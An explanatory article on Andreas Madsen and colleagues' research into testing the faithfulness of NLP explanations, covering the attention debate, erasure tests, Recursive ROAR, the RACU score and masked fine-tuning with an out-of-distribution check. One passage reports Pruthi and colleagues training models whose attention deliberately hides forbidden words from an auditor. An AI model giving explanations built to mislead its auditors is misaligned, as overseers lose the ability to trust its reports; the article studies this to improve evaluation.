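# Measuring whether explanations of language models are faithful: the work of Andreas Madsen, Siva Reddy and Sarath Chandar

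## What a faithfulness test has to show

A text classifier is a model that reads a piece of writing and assigns it a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a review got its label. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain such models to people, have built many methods for explaining predictions. A common kind highlights the words that supposedly mattered most, but the highlights can look right to a reader and still misdescribe what the model did. Between 2021 and 2024, Andreas Madsen, a doctoral student in Montreal, worked with his supervisors Sarath Chandar and Siva Reddy on how to test for such errors.

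In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used a model to score a rambling complaint about a film, with "what a waste of time" near its end. The score was 0.01, which means clearly negative. The model's attention weights, which set how heavily each position in the text counts towards the prediction, were concentrated on the word "waste". Most people would accept that as the reason for the score. Jain and Wallace then moved the weight onto the word "was", left every other parameter unchanged, and got 0.01 again. "Waste" is the more sensible explanation, but both sets of weights fit the output equally well, and they can't both identify the word responsible. If "waste" did not drive the score, the original explanation is wrong in a way that no reader would notice.

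### Faithful and plausible

Madsen's papers use the definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP stands for natural language processing). A faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

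People can write an answer key for sentiment labels by reading each review and deciding whether it is positive, but they can't write one for explanations. They would have to know which words the model relied on, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. They can mark the words they would have relied on themselves, but agreement with those marks measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The two differ most when the model gets a review wrong, because a person's reasons for the right label don't explain how the model reached the wrong one.

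Testing whether explanations help people do their work has the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions even though every highlight was random, because highlights that looked sensible would signal a correct answer.

Every faithfulness test is a proxy. It measures a property that a faithful explanation should have, so the result is only as good as the assumption linking that property to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg add that tests should report a degree of faithfulness for a particular model and task, rather than a yes-or-no verdict. They reason that any explanation simple enough for people to understand leaves something out, so there will always be inputs where it departs from the model.

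### The papers and the survey

Madsen's doctorate ran from September 2020 to December 2024 (Chandar Lab, *Publications by Andreas Madsen*), and three of its papers matter here. The first is a survey of explanation methods by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar. The second, published in 2022 by Madsen, Nicholas Meade, Vaibhav Adlakha and Reddy, tests explanations by masking words and retraining the model. The third, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024), by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, removes the need for retraining. Madsen's doctoral thesis, *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* (2024), records who did what. Madsen wrote the survey and devised its classification. For the 2022 paper, Adlakha wrote the method section, Meade studied how concentrated the attention weights are, and Reddy proposed developing a measure of faithfulness. Madsen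 had the idea for the 2024 paper and ran all its experiments, while Chandar scoped the project and found the statistical check it uses for unfamiliar inputs.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), covers explanations that are computed after a model has been trained and play no part in its design. Intrinsic explanations, by contrast, are meant to follow from the way the model is built, and attention weights are the standard example. Post-hoc methods suit companies that already have a model and can't redesign it, and they don't affect its performance. Critics reply that there is little reason to expect a true explanation from a model that wasn't designed to be explained. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other.

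The survey's main table sorts explanation methods by how they communicate with the reader (rows) and what information they need (columns). The rows run from highlighted input words through altered examples, influential training examples and explanations in sentences to general rules that describe a whole model. The columns run from the model's outputs alone, through the training data and the gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in the input), to complete access to the weights. Methods lower in the table are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less closely.

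The survey adopts three levels of evaluation from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. At the first, evaluators compare the explanation with the model to test its faithfulness. At the second, they test whether the explanation helps people with a simple task. In one such experiment, people had to pick the better of two classifiers from a handful of explained examples. When a method called SP-LIME chose the examples, 89% succeeded, compared with 75% when the examples were random. At the third and most demanding level, evaluators try the explanation in its real setting, for instance to see whether patients survive more often when doctors have it. NLP researchers rarely do this because it takes so long.

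Madsen and colleagues found that the surveyed papers often used their own measures to check their methods, and that authors modified even the established tests. That makes results hard to compare, and a modified test may no longer measure what the original did. Two of the survey's closing suggestions point towards Madsen's later work. One is that researchers and reviewers should value papers whose whole subject is measurement. The other is to look for a middle ground in which a model's training makes post-hoc explanation easier. There was already a hint that this could work, since adding noise to the training images in computer vision had produced better highlightings.

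### Five importance measures

Madsen's tests deal with the first row of the survey's table, particularly importance measures. An importance measure scores or ranks each input token by how much it mattered to a prediction. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads as a unit. Five importance measures recur. In their formulas, $x$ is the text, and each token $x_i$ is a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. $f(x)_c$ is the model's raw score for the label $c$.

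Attention, in the models at issue here, sits on top of a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions and produces an internal vector $h_i$ at each position. From these vectors the model computes one weight per position:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^\top v)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^\top v)}, \qquad u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b)$$

The model learns the parameters $W$, $b$ and $v$. The weights are positive and add up to one. The model multiplies each $h_i$ by its weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sum. The explanation is the list of weights, with $\alpha_i$ as the importance of token $i$.

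The gradient method measures how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in a token:

$$E_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x)_c \rVert_2$$

For each token, the gradient has one value for every word in the vocabulary, and the norm reduces these values to a single number. That number can't be negative, so the gradient norm is an absolute measure. Unlike a signed measure, it doesn't distinguish tokens that support a label from tokens that count against it. Dropping the minus signs turns a signed measure into an absolute one, but the signs can't be recovered afterwards.

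Input times gradient keeps the sign. It multiplies the gradient by the input, element by element:

$$E = x \odot \nabla_x f(x)_c$$

Since only one entry per token is not zero, that entry is the token's score.

Both methods look at the model's response at one point only, and a token can matter a great deal while the gradient at that point happens to be zero. Integrated gradient therefore averages over $k$ steps on the way from an uninformative input $r$ to the real text:

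$$E = (x - r) \odot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{s=1}^{k} \nabla_{\tilde{x}_s} f(\tilde{x}_s)_c, \qquad \tilde{x}_s = r + \frac{s}{k}(x - r)$$

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) set $r$ to zero and $k$ to 50 in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, which makes the method take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

Leave-one-out needs no gradients at all. It removes or masks one token at a time and records how far the score falls:

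$$E_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{-i})_c$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$. Masking replaces a token with a placeholder, so the text keeps its length. Leave-one-out is signed because removing a token can raise the score as well as lower it.

We can compare attention and leave-one-out using an example in which a model gives the sentence "the movie is great" a score of 2.0 for "positive". The numbers are invented.

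| Token | Attention weight | Score with the token masked | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| movie | 0.15 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| is | 0.10 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| great | 0.70 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

Both measures rank "great" first, but they disagree about the other words. Under leave-one-out, "is" counts slightly against the label, which an attention weight can't show because it is never negative. We can't tell from the table which measure is closer to what the model did.

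### Three ways of testing attention

Researchers debated what a faithfulness test has to show when they argued about attention weights, which many papers had presented as explanations without checking whether they were faithful. Jain and Wallace started the debate with two experiments.

One paper ranked the tokens of each text by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of tokens and around 0 when they are unrelated. In the invented example, attention and the sizes of the leave-one-out changes agree on five pairs out of six, so τ is 0.67. For the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, attention's average correlation with the other two measures was between 0.33 and 0.40. For newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. Gradient and leave-one-out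 agreed with each other noticeably better than either did with attention.

A likely reason is that $\alpha_i$ weighs the vector $h_i$, not the token. As Madsen points out, a BiLSTM can move or merge information between positions before attention is applied, so a large weight at "waste" may be a weight on information from other positions. Jain and Wallace's comparison fits this explanation. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that treats each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to 0.69 for the film sentences and to about 0.65 for the newsgroup posts.

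However, the comparison tests faithfulness only if the gradient and leave-one-out are themselves faithful, as Jain and Wallace acknowledged. Wiegreffe and Pinter, otherwise their sharpest critics, found the experiment convincing in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Madsen and colleagues did not, and their argument is stronger. If two rankings disagree, at least one is inaccurate, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement doesn't show that either is faithful, since two measures can share a fault.

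In the other experiment, the one with "waste" and "was", Jain and Wallace shuffled a trained model's attention weights at random, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. Shuffling the weights for the film complaint typically changed the output by 0.006. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) later summarized their answer to whether different weights change the prediction as "largely they do not". Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar conclusion by setting the highest weights to zero. They often had to remove a great many before the prediction changed.

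Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the model computes attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced that component's output with weights of their own, chosen separately for each text. An average review in their film data has 179 tokens, and the model reduces all of them to one number, so we should expect some other set of weights to give the same result. Madsen and colleagues argue that the altered weights may be ones no real text would produce, so the model's response to them is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. This concern recurs throughout their own work.

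Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention. They set all the attention weights equal and trained the models again. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records of possible diabetes patients. The dispute is therefore irrelevant for the news data, because attention weights can't reveal much about a model that does about as well without learning them.

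Instead of writing in weights by hand, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model with an objective that rewards it for making the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. The attention of models trained this way did differ from the original's, but by less than the hand-made weights did. They then gave the weights to a much simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. On the film sentences, this network scored 0.824 with the original model's weights and 0.592 with the second model's. On longer film reviews, the scores were 0.905 and 0.700. On records of anemia patients, the second model's weights did just as well as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the lower scores on the film texts as a sign that ordinary attention weights carry information about which words matter.

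Pruthi and colleagues (2019) came to the opposite view in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They had in mind an auditor who checks the attention weights to see whether a model uses words it shouldn't, and they trained models to keep their attention off a chosen set of forbidden words. Madsen and colleagues report that the attention changed substantially and performance did not suffer.

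These results don't test the original model's explanation, because they come from a different network that was trained to mislead. That network may have learned to reach the same labels in another way, in which case its different attention could be faithful to it. Madsen and colleagues accept deliberate deception as a criticism of the hand-altered weights but reject it as a measure of faithfulness.

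### Erasing the important words

Madsen bases his requirements for a better test on these faults. The test should not assume that anyone knows the true explanation. It should examine the specific model being explained, on its ordinary data. Planting a known clue in the texts lets researchers check an explanation, but only on whether it identifies that clue. The test should also work for any importance measure and any classification task, take a reasonable amount of computation, and give the model only the kinds of input it has learned to handle.

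The erasure test comes close. Madsen and colleagues take it from Samek and colleagues (2017), who worked on images, and its idea is that if certain tokens are truly important, hiding them must hurt the model more than hiding random ones. To run it:

1. Compute the importance measure for every text in the test set and rank the tokens of each text.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in each text and record the model's performance.
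3. Mask 10% of the tokens at random instead and record the performance again. This is the random baseline.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, and plot the two curves.

Suppose a sentiment model is right 90% of the time on whole reviews, 85% with a random fifth of the tokens masked, and 65% with the supposedly most important fifth masked. The 20-point gap between random and targeted masking is evidence that the importance measure found words the model was using. If accuracy were the same under both kinds of masking, the measure would have done no better than choosing words at random. The size of the gap also gives the kind of graded answer that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for. The test doesn't require knowing the right explanation or having access to the model's internals.

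It falls short on the last requirement. A classifier trained only on whole reviews may never have had to label one with a fifth of its words missing. Such a text is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the model was trained on, and the model's response to it may be arbitrary. Performance may therefore drop because the text is unusual rather than because the model lost information it needed, and only the loss of information is relevant to faithfulness.

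The random baseline doesn't cancel this out. An importance measure may hide mostly adjectives, or several words in a row, while random masking hides scattered words and punctuation, including articles and commas. One pattern can disrupt the model's predictions more than the other for reasons unrelated to importance, which can make a poor measure look faithful or a good one look useless. Leave-one-out has the same weakness, since it computes its scores by running the model on texts with a word missing.

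Madsen's two later papers both address this by changing the model's training data. The 2022 paper retrains the model on the masked texts, a remedy Hooker and colleagues introduced for images in 2019. The 2024 paper instead includes masked words in the original fine-tuning.

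## Masking words and retraining the model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how badly unfamiliar inputs can distort an erasure test. Their classifier labelled 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. A model trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still in the pictures, but the original model couldn't use it.

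They called their test ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester ranks the features of every input in the training and test sets by importance, replaces the top-ranked features with filler, trains a new model on the altered training set and measures its performance on the altered test set. For the baseline, the tester does the same with randomly chosen features. The new model learns that the filler is uninformative, so a drop in performance below the baseline is more likely to reflect lost information.

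Madsen and colleagues adapted ROAR to text in 2022 by masking tokens instead of replacing pixels. They also changed it to handle redundancy, where a second clue in the text lets the model give the same answer after the first is masked.

### Recomputing the scores

Hooker and colleagues point out two possible reasons when performance doesn't fall in ROAR. Either the importance measure picked features the model didn't need, or it picked the right ones but the same information was available in the remaining features. The 2022 paper illustrates this with the review "The movie is great . I really liked it .", which has ten tokens, counting the full stops. Each 10% step therefore masks one token, shown here as a black square.

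| Share masked | ROAR | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The movie is great . I really liked it . | The movie is great . I really liked it . |
| 10% | The movie is ■ . I really liked it . | The movie is ■ . I really liked it . |
| 20% | The ■ is ■ . I really liked it . | The movie is ■ . I really ■ it . |

Suppose the original model relies on "great" and ignores "liked". A faithful measure ranks "great" first and gives "liked" a low score. ROAR keeps using this ranking, so it masks "movie" next. The retrained model can still get the sentiment from "liked", so performance stays high and the faithful explanation looks useless. Recursive ROAR recomputes the scores using the model trained without "great". That model depends on "liked", so a faithful measure now ranks "liked" first, and the tester masks it next.

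The full procedure is:

1. Train the model on the original texts and record its performance on the test set.
2. Use that model to score every token in the training and test texts by its importance for the correct label.
3. Mask the top 10% of tokens in each text.
4. Train a new model on the masked training texts and record its performance on the masked test texts.
5. Use the new model to score the remaining tokens. Mask another 10% of the original length, leave the earlier masks in place, and train again. Continue until everything is masked.
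6. Repeat the masking and retraining with randomly chosen tokens to get the baseline.
7. Run the whole process several times with different random seeds, because training runs differ.

Madsen and colleagues checked the recursive version on an artificial problem that Hooker and colleagues had used for ROAR. Each example has 16 features and a label $y$:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & z > 0 \\ 0 & z \le 0 \end{cases}$$

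The values $z$, $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ are drawn at random for each example, while the vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ stay fixed. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features contain information about $z$, and they are redundant with one another. The correct order removes these four features first, and the worst order removes them last. Using the weights of a linear model as the importance measure, Madsen and colleagues found that Recursive ROAR gave the same accuracy curve as the correct order, while ROAR's curve lay between those of the correct and worst orders.

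This is good evidence that recomputing the scores fixes the redundancy problem, but only in a small linear example. Also, the "correct" order describes where the data contain information about the label, which isn't quite the same as what the model used. The formula implies that a model can use the other 12 features to estimate the shared noise $\eta$ and subtract it, so a faithful explanation might rank some of them highly.

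Recomputing the scores also makes a difference on real texts. The Diabetes dataset consists of hospital records that average about 2,200 tokens, and the model has to decide whether the patient has diabetes. The gradient method looked no better than random masking under ROAR but clearly faithful under Recursive ROAR, probably because records that long contain the same evidence many times.

### Turning the curves into a score

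To compare results across papers, Madsen and colleagues summarize each pair of curves in a number called RACU, for relative area between curves. Let $m_i$ be the share of tokens masked at step $i$, $b_i$ the performance under random masking, and $p_i$ the performance when the importance measure chooses the masks. At the last step, $I$, everything is masked. Then

$$\mathrm{ACU} = \sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(m_{i+1}-m_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]$$

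$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\mathrm{ACU}}{\sum_{i=0}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(m_{i+1}-m_i)\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

ACU is the area between the two curves, and it counts as negative wherever the explanation's curve lies above the baseline. The denominator is the area between the baseline and the performance with everything masked. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Share masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
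|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 90 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 50 |
| Explanation | 90 | 65 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Baseline minus explanation | 0 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Baseline minus fully masked performance | 40 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 0 |

Each step is 0.25 wide, and we average the gaps at its two ends. The ACU is 0.25 × (10 + 20 + 17.5 + 7.5) = 13.75. The denominator is 0.25 × (37.5 + 30 + 20 + 7.5) = 23.75, so RACU is 58%.

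The denominator represents an explanation so good that performance drops to the fully masked level immediately. No explanation can achieve that, because both curves start from the same unmasked performance and this point adds nothing to the numerator. In the example, an explanation that reached 50 at the first step would have an ACU of 18.75 and a RACU of 79%, which is the maximum. With steps of 10% and the same baseline, the maximum would be about 92%. We calculated these maximums ourselves. Madsen and colleagues recommend RACU partly because they consider it independent of the step size, but its maximum depends on the step size, so scores from tests with different steps are not strictly comparable.

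A single RACU score also hides the shape of the curve, so it is best read alongside the curve itself. An importance measure that finds the top few words but ranks the rest worse than random can score near zero. In the 2022 results, the largest drop in performance tended to come within the first 10% or 20% of tokens, and the ranking of the remaining tokens was noisier.

### Results for eight datasets

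Madsen and colleagues applied the test to the BiLSTM with attention from Jain and Wallace's experiments and to RoBERTa-base, a pre-trained language model with 125 million parameters, which they fine-tuned for each task. They tested attention, gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradient, but left attention out for RoBERTa because it has many sets of attention weights and there is no agreed way to combine them into one score per token. They ran each combination with five seeds.

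IMDB contains film reviews, SST contains sentences from film reviews, and Diabetes and Anemia contain hospital records. In SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The three bAbI datasets consist of artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three sentences from the story to answer. The table gives RACU in percent for five of the eight datasets.

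| Dataset | Model | Attention | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BiLSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| SST | BiLSTM | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SST | RoBERTa | – | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | – | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Diabetes | BiLSTM | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
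| Diabetes | RoBERTa | – | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | BiLSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| bAbI-3 | RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

On SNLI, integrated gradient did worse than random masking for the BiLSTM and better than any other measure for RoBERTa. The order can also reverse between tasks for the same model. With RoBERTa, integrated gradient beat plain gradient on SNLI but scored −27.9 against plain gradient's 34.0 on bAbI-3. The bAbI-3 scores are imprecise, but their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, running from about −77 to −10 for integrated gradient and from 19 to 49 for plain gradient. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so they make no general recommendation and advise people to test the measures on their own model and task.

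For the BiLSTM, attention had the highest score of the four measures on five of the eight datasets, although the intervals often overlapped. This is evidence against the view that attention weights are unfaithful in general. The result applies only to a BiLSTM with a single attention layer, and even there attention's score on SST was mediocre. Where attention scores well, it is convenient because the model already computes the weights.

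In the main text, Madsen and colleagues give another reason to prefer attention. It is sparser than the other measures, meaning that it concentrates its total score on fewer tokens, and people usually find such explanations easier to understand. In the appendix, however, they report that attention was the sparsest measure on only some datasets, particularly bAbI, while integrated gradient was usually the sparsest on the others. They also doubted that the differences would matter in practice, so sparsity is a weak reason to choose attention.

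Integrated gradient takes 50 times as much computation as plain gradient, but the gap shrinks once training time is included. One masking step on IMDB with RoBERTa took 10 minutes with plain gradient and 2 hours and 10 minutes with integrated gradient. Madsen and colleagues say the extra computation is rarely worthwhile. That seems slightly too harsh for RoBERTa, since integrated gradient beat plain gradient on IMDB, SST and SNLI by more than the margin of error. But it was the worst measure for RoBERTa on all three bAbI tasks, so it still needs to be tested despite its theoretical advantages.

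### When the curve rises

Masking more of a text shouldn't improve a model's performance. If it does, the likely cause is class leakage, in which the pattern of masking reveals the correct label because the tester used that label to choose what to mask.

Madsen and colleagues explain it with a thought experiment about film reviews. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, so that it identifies them with 60% accuracy. An importance measure might rank it highly for positive reviews but not for negative ones. The tester then masks "and" only in the positive reviews. In the new dataset, any review that still contains "and" must be negative, and the retrained model can learn this rule even though "and" was only a weak clue in the original data.

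Using the model's predicted label would avoid the leak but cause another problem. When the prediction is wrong, masking the words that led to it can make the model more accurate, so the result would depend on how often the model was right. Recomputing the scores reduces the leak somewhat. In the next round, "and" should become important for negative reviews, and the tester would mask it there too. But it may not rank highly enough to be masked in every review, and masking other words may create new leaks.

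Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make an importance measure look less faithful than it is, but never more. We can check this using the analysis by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If a model can see which features are missing, as it can when a placeholder marks them, then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C)$$

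Here $x'$ is the masked input, $C$ is the correct label and $M$ is the pattern of masks. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one quantity from another. On the right, the first term is what we learn about the label from the remaining features once we know the pattern, and the second is the leak. The leak can't be negative, so it can only add to the information available to the retrained model. More information generally means better performance and therefore a lower faithfulness score. Random masking doesn't depend on the label, so the baseline has no leak. The argument is sound, then, when we compare one measure with random masking.

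It doesn't protect comparisons between measures. If the more faithful of two measures leaks more, it can get the lower score. Rong and colleagues found that leakage was severe for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A network that saw only which pixels had been removed reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. When they filled the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, which made the pattern harder to see, one explanation method moved from last to first among four. Leakage may also have contributed to Hooker and colleagues' finding that gradient and integrated gradient did worse than random on all three of their image datasets.

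This problem could affect the 2022 paper's main findings because they are comparisons. The −27.9 for integrated gradient on bAbI-3 is especially doubtful. Performance on that task rose slightly at 60% masking, and when Madsen and colleagues masked one token at a time, performance with integrated gradient rose after only two. Some of the negative score may come from leakage. The paper treats a curve at or above the baseline as a sign that the measure is unfaithful, but a tester should first check whether the curve rises.

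The argument about leakage also doesn't rule out other errors that make a measure look too good. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring an image explanation often improved its ROAR score, although blurring can't add information about the model.

### Step size, bias and the wrong model

Recursive ROAR can miss redundancies when it masks 10% of the tokens at each step. All the tokens masked in one step come from the same ranking, so a second token that gives the same clue can stay unmasked until the tester next recomputes the scores. To see how much this matters, Madsen and colleagues masked one token at a time, up to ten. On Diabetes, RoBERTa's performance with integrated gradient was 65% after a single 10% step, which masked about 51 tokens, and 55% after ten tokens masked one at a time. Masking a fifth as many tokens lowered performance more because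 the tester chose each one after retraining the model.

They say the step size affects the results but not the conclusions. This is true of the general conclusion that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, but the rankings of individual measures change. For the BiLSTM on IMDB, integrated gradient has the highest RACU but was the worst measure over the first ten tokens. On all three bAbI tasks, it has the lowest RACU but was among the best over the first ten tokens. The two versions cover different parts of the curve, so their rankings can differ. Small steps are the better test for someone who plans to show users only the top few words.

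Biased data also cause problems at the other end of the curve, where everything is masked. A model should do about as well there as one that always guesses the most common label, and on seven of the datasets it roughly did. On SNLI, always guessing the most common label gives 34%, but the BiLSTM still achieved 67% and RoBERTa 71%, because Madsen and colleagues had masked only one of the two sentences and the other often gives away the answer. Since the BiLSTM started at 78%, masking could lower its performance by only 11 points. RACU divides by an area that depends on this range, so small differences between curves become large differences in score. This is one reason the reversal on SNLI looks so large. If the range is close to zero, RACU becomes erratic, and its confidence intervals should be very wide.

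Retraining also limits where researchers can use the test. The RoBERTa experiments add up to about 32.5 days of computation on a single graphics processor, about two-thirds of it for integrated gradient. The tester must be able to train the model many times and must score every training text after each round, which rules out slow importance measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, notes that researchers have used ROAR only at small scale, but still considers it one of the more defensible tests.

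The masked points on the curve come from newly trained models, not from the one the tester wanted to explain, and this would be true even with unlimited computing power. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures how faithful an explanation is for an architecture on a task. They suggest that the confidence intervals show what to expect from an individual model, but the intervals are for the average of five runs, and individual models may vary more. Their finding that faithfulness depends on the model makes this limitation more serious. Madsen later wrote that a good result on the retrained models could create false confidence in explanations of the model that people actually use.

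## Fine-tuning a model so that masking needs no retraining

Recursive ROAR retrains the model because an ordinary classifier doesn't work well on heavily masked texts. RoBERTa, a masked language model, is pre-trained to predict tokens hidden behind a [MASK] placeholder. But pre-training usually hides only 12% or 15% of the tokens, while an erasure test hides up to 100%, and fine-tuning on unmasked texts may weaken the model's ability to handle the placeholder. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) therefore include masked texts in the fine-tuning. The resulting model can perform its normal task and can also be used in the erasure test without retraining.

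They call this a faithfulness measurable model. It lets a tester check any importance measure on the model people will actually use, but it doesn't come with a faithful explanation, and one may not exist. In their 2021 survey, they had hoped for this kind of middle ground, where training makes post-hoc explanation easier.

The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model with masks in half of every batch.
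2. Check that the masked test texts are not out-of-distribution inputs for this model.
3. Run the recursive erasure test on the same model.

### Masked fine-tuning

A model trains on small batches of texts. In masked fine-tuning, the tester leaves half the texts in each batch unmasked. For each of the others, the tester draws a masking rate between 0 and 100%, with every rate equally likely, and masks each token with that probability. At a rate of 40%, a review of 20 tokens loses about eight. The unmasked texts preserve the model's normal performance, while the masked ones teach it to use the tokens that remain. Madsen and colleagues put both kinds in every batch because alternating between them can make training unstable.

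They also use two copies of the validation set, one whole and one with random masks, to choose the best version of the model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) had a similar idea in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but their version supported only a fixed number of masked tokens. Drawing a new masking rate for each text prepares the model for every point on the erasure curve.

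Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, on 16 datasets with five seeds each. On unmasked texts, the models did as well as ordinarily fine-tuned ones, and slightly better on some tasks, but they needed up to about twice as many passes through the training data. Masking every training text instead of half of them lowered performance and often stopped the model from learning the task.

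When every token is masked, a model should score the same as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning scored lower, which is direct evidence that masking itself impairs their predictions. Models with masked fine-tuning reached the expected score.

Training didn't always converge. On bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, as many as three of the five RoBERTa-large runs failed. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which they had taken from other tasks, were the cause. They excluded the failed runs from their average across datasets. RoBERTa-base was also erratic on CB, which has only 200 training texts. Its average score there was 65%, with a confidence interval from 17% to 83%. Testers should check each run's ordinary performance before measuring faithfulness.

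### Checking that masked texts look familiar

Nobody knows how accurate a model should be with half the tokens masked, so performance alone can't show whether masked inputs are out of distribution. Madsen and colleagues instead test the model's internal activations with MaSF, which Haroush, Frostig and colleagues developed for image classifiers in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (2021). The name stands for Max-Simes-Fisher, the order in which the test combines the evidence.

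MaSF assumes that a masked test text comes from the same distribution as the randomly masked validation texts. It then calculates a p-value, the probability that a text from that distribution would look at least as unusual as this one. A small p-value is evidence against the assumption.

1. Run the validation texts through the model and record the activations in every layer. For each activation, keep only its largest value across the tokens of a text.
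2. Do the same for a test text, masked according to the importance measure. Each value gets a small p-value if it is unusually low or high compared with the validation values.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer using Simes's method.
4. Combine the layers using Fisher's method to get one p-value for the text.
5. Combine the p-values of all the test texts using Simes's method again. A result below 0.05 means that some of the masked texts are probably out-of-distribution.

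The tester has to combine the p-values because a model has so many activations that some will look odd by chance. Simes's method sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

$$\min_{i} \; q_{(i)}\,\frac{N}{i}$$

where $q_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest. Take the four values 0.01, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.80. Multiplying them by 4/1, 4/2, 4/3 and 4/4 gives 0.04, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.80, so the result is 0.04. A single very small value can decide the outcome, which is useful when only a few activations are abnormal.

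Fisher's method calculates $-2\sum_i \ln p_i$, which is 18.5 for the same four values. It responds to weak evidence spread over many layers. The layers aren't independent, so MaSF can't use the standard formula, which would turn 18.5 into a p-value of about 0.018. Instead, it compares 18.5 with the Fisher values of the validation texts. MaSF makes the same kind of comparison after combining the activations in each layer.

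The tester needs to repeat the check for every importance measure and masking level, because masks chosen by importance form different patterns from random ones. The masked texts passed in almost all cases after masked fine-tuning, but failed on most datasets after ordinary fine-tuning, including MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. They passed even after ordinary fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Madsen and colleagues suspect that its 7,542 training texts were too few to make the model forget the placeholder.

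Models for a few datasets, such as bAbI-2, failed the MaSF check at 100% masking even after masked fine-tuning, although they performed as expected there. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to the check itself, because very few validation texts are completely masked and MaSF has little to compare with. This explanation is plausible, so a failure at 100% masking isn't enough to reject a model. MaSF also doesn't measure how well a model performs, so testers have to read it together with the performance figures.

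### Scores on the model itself

The erasure test then runs as in Recursive ROAR, with recomputed importance scores and a random baseline, but uses the same model throughout. Because the model isn't retrained, only the test texts need importance scores.

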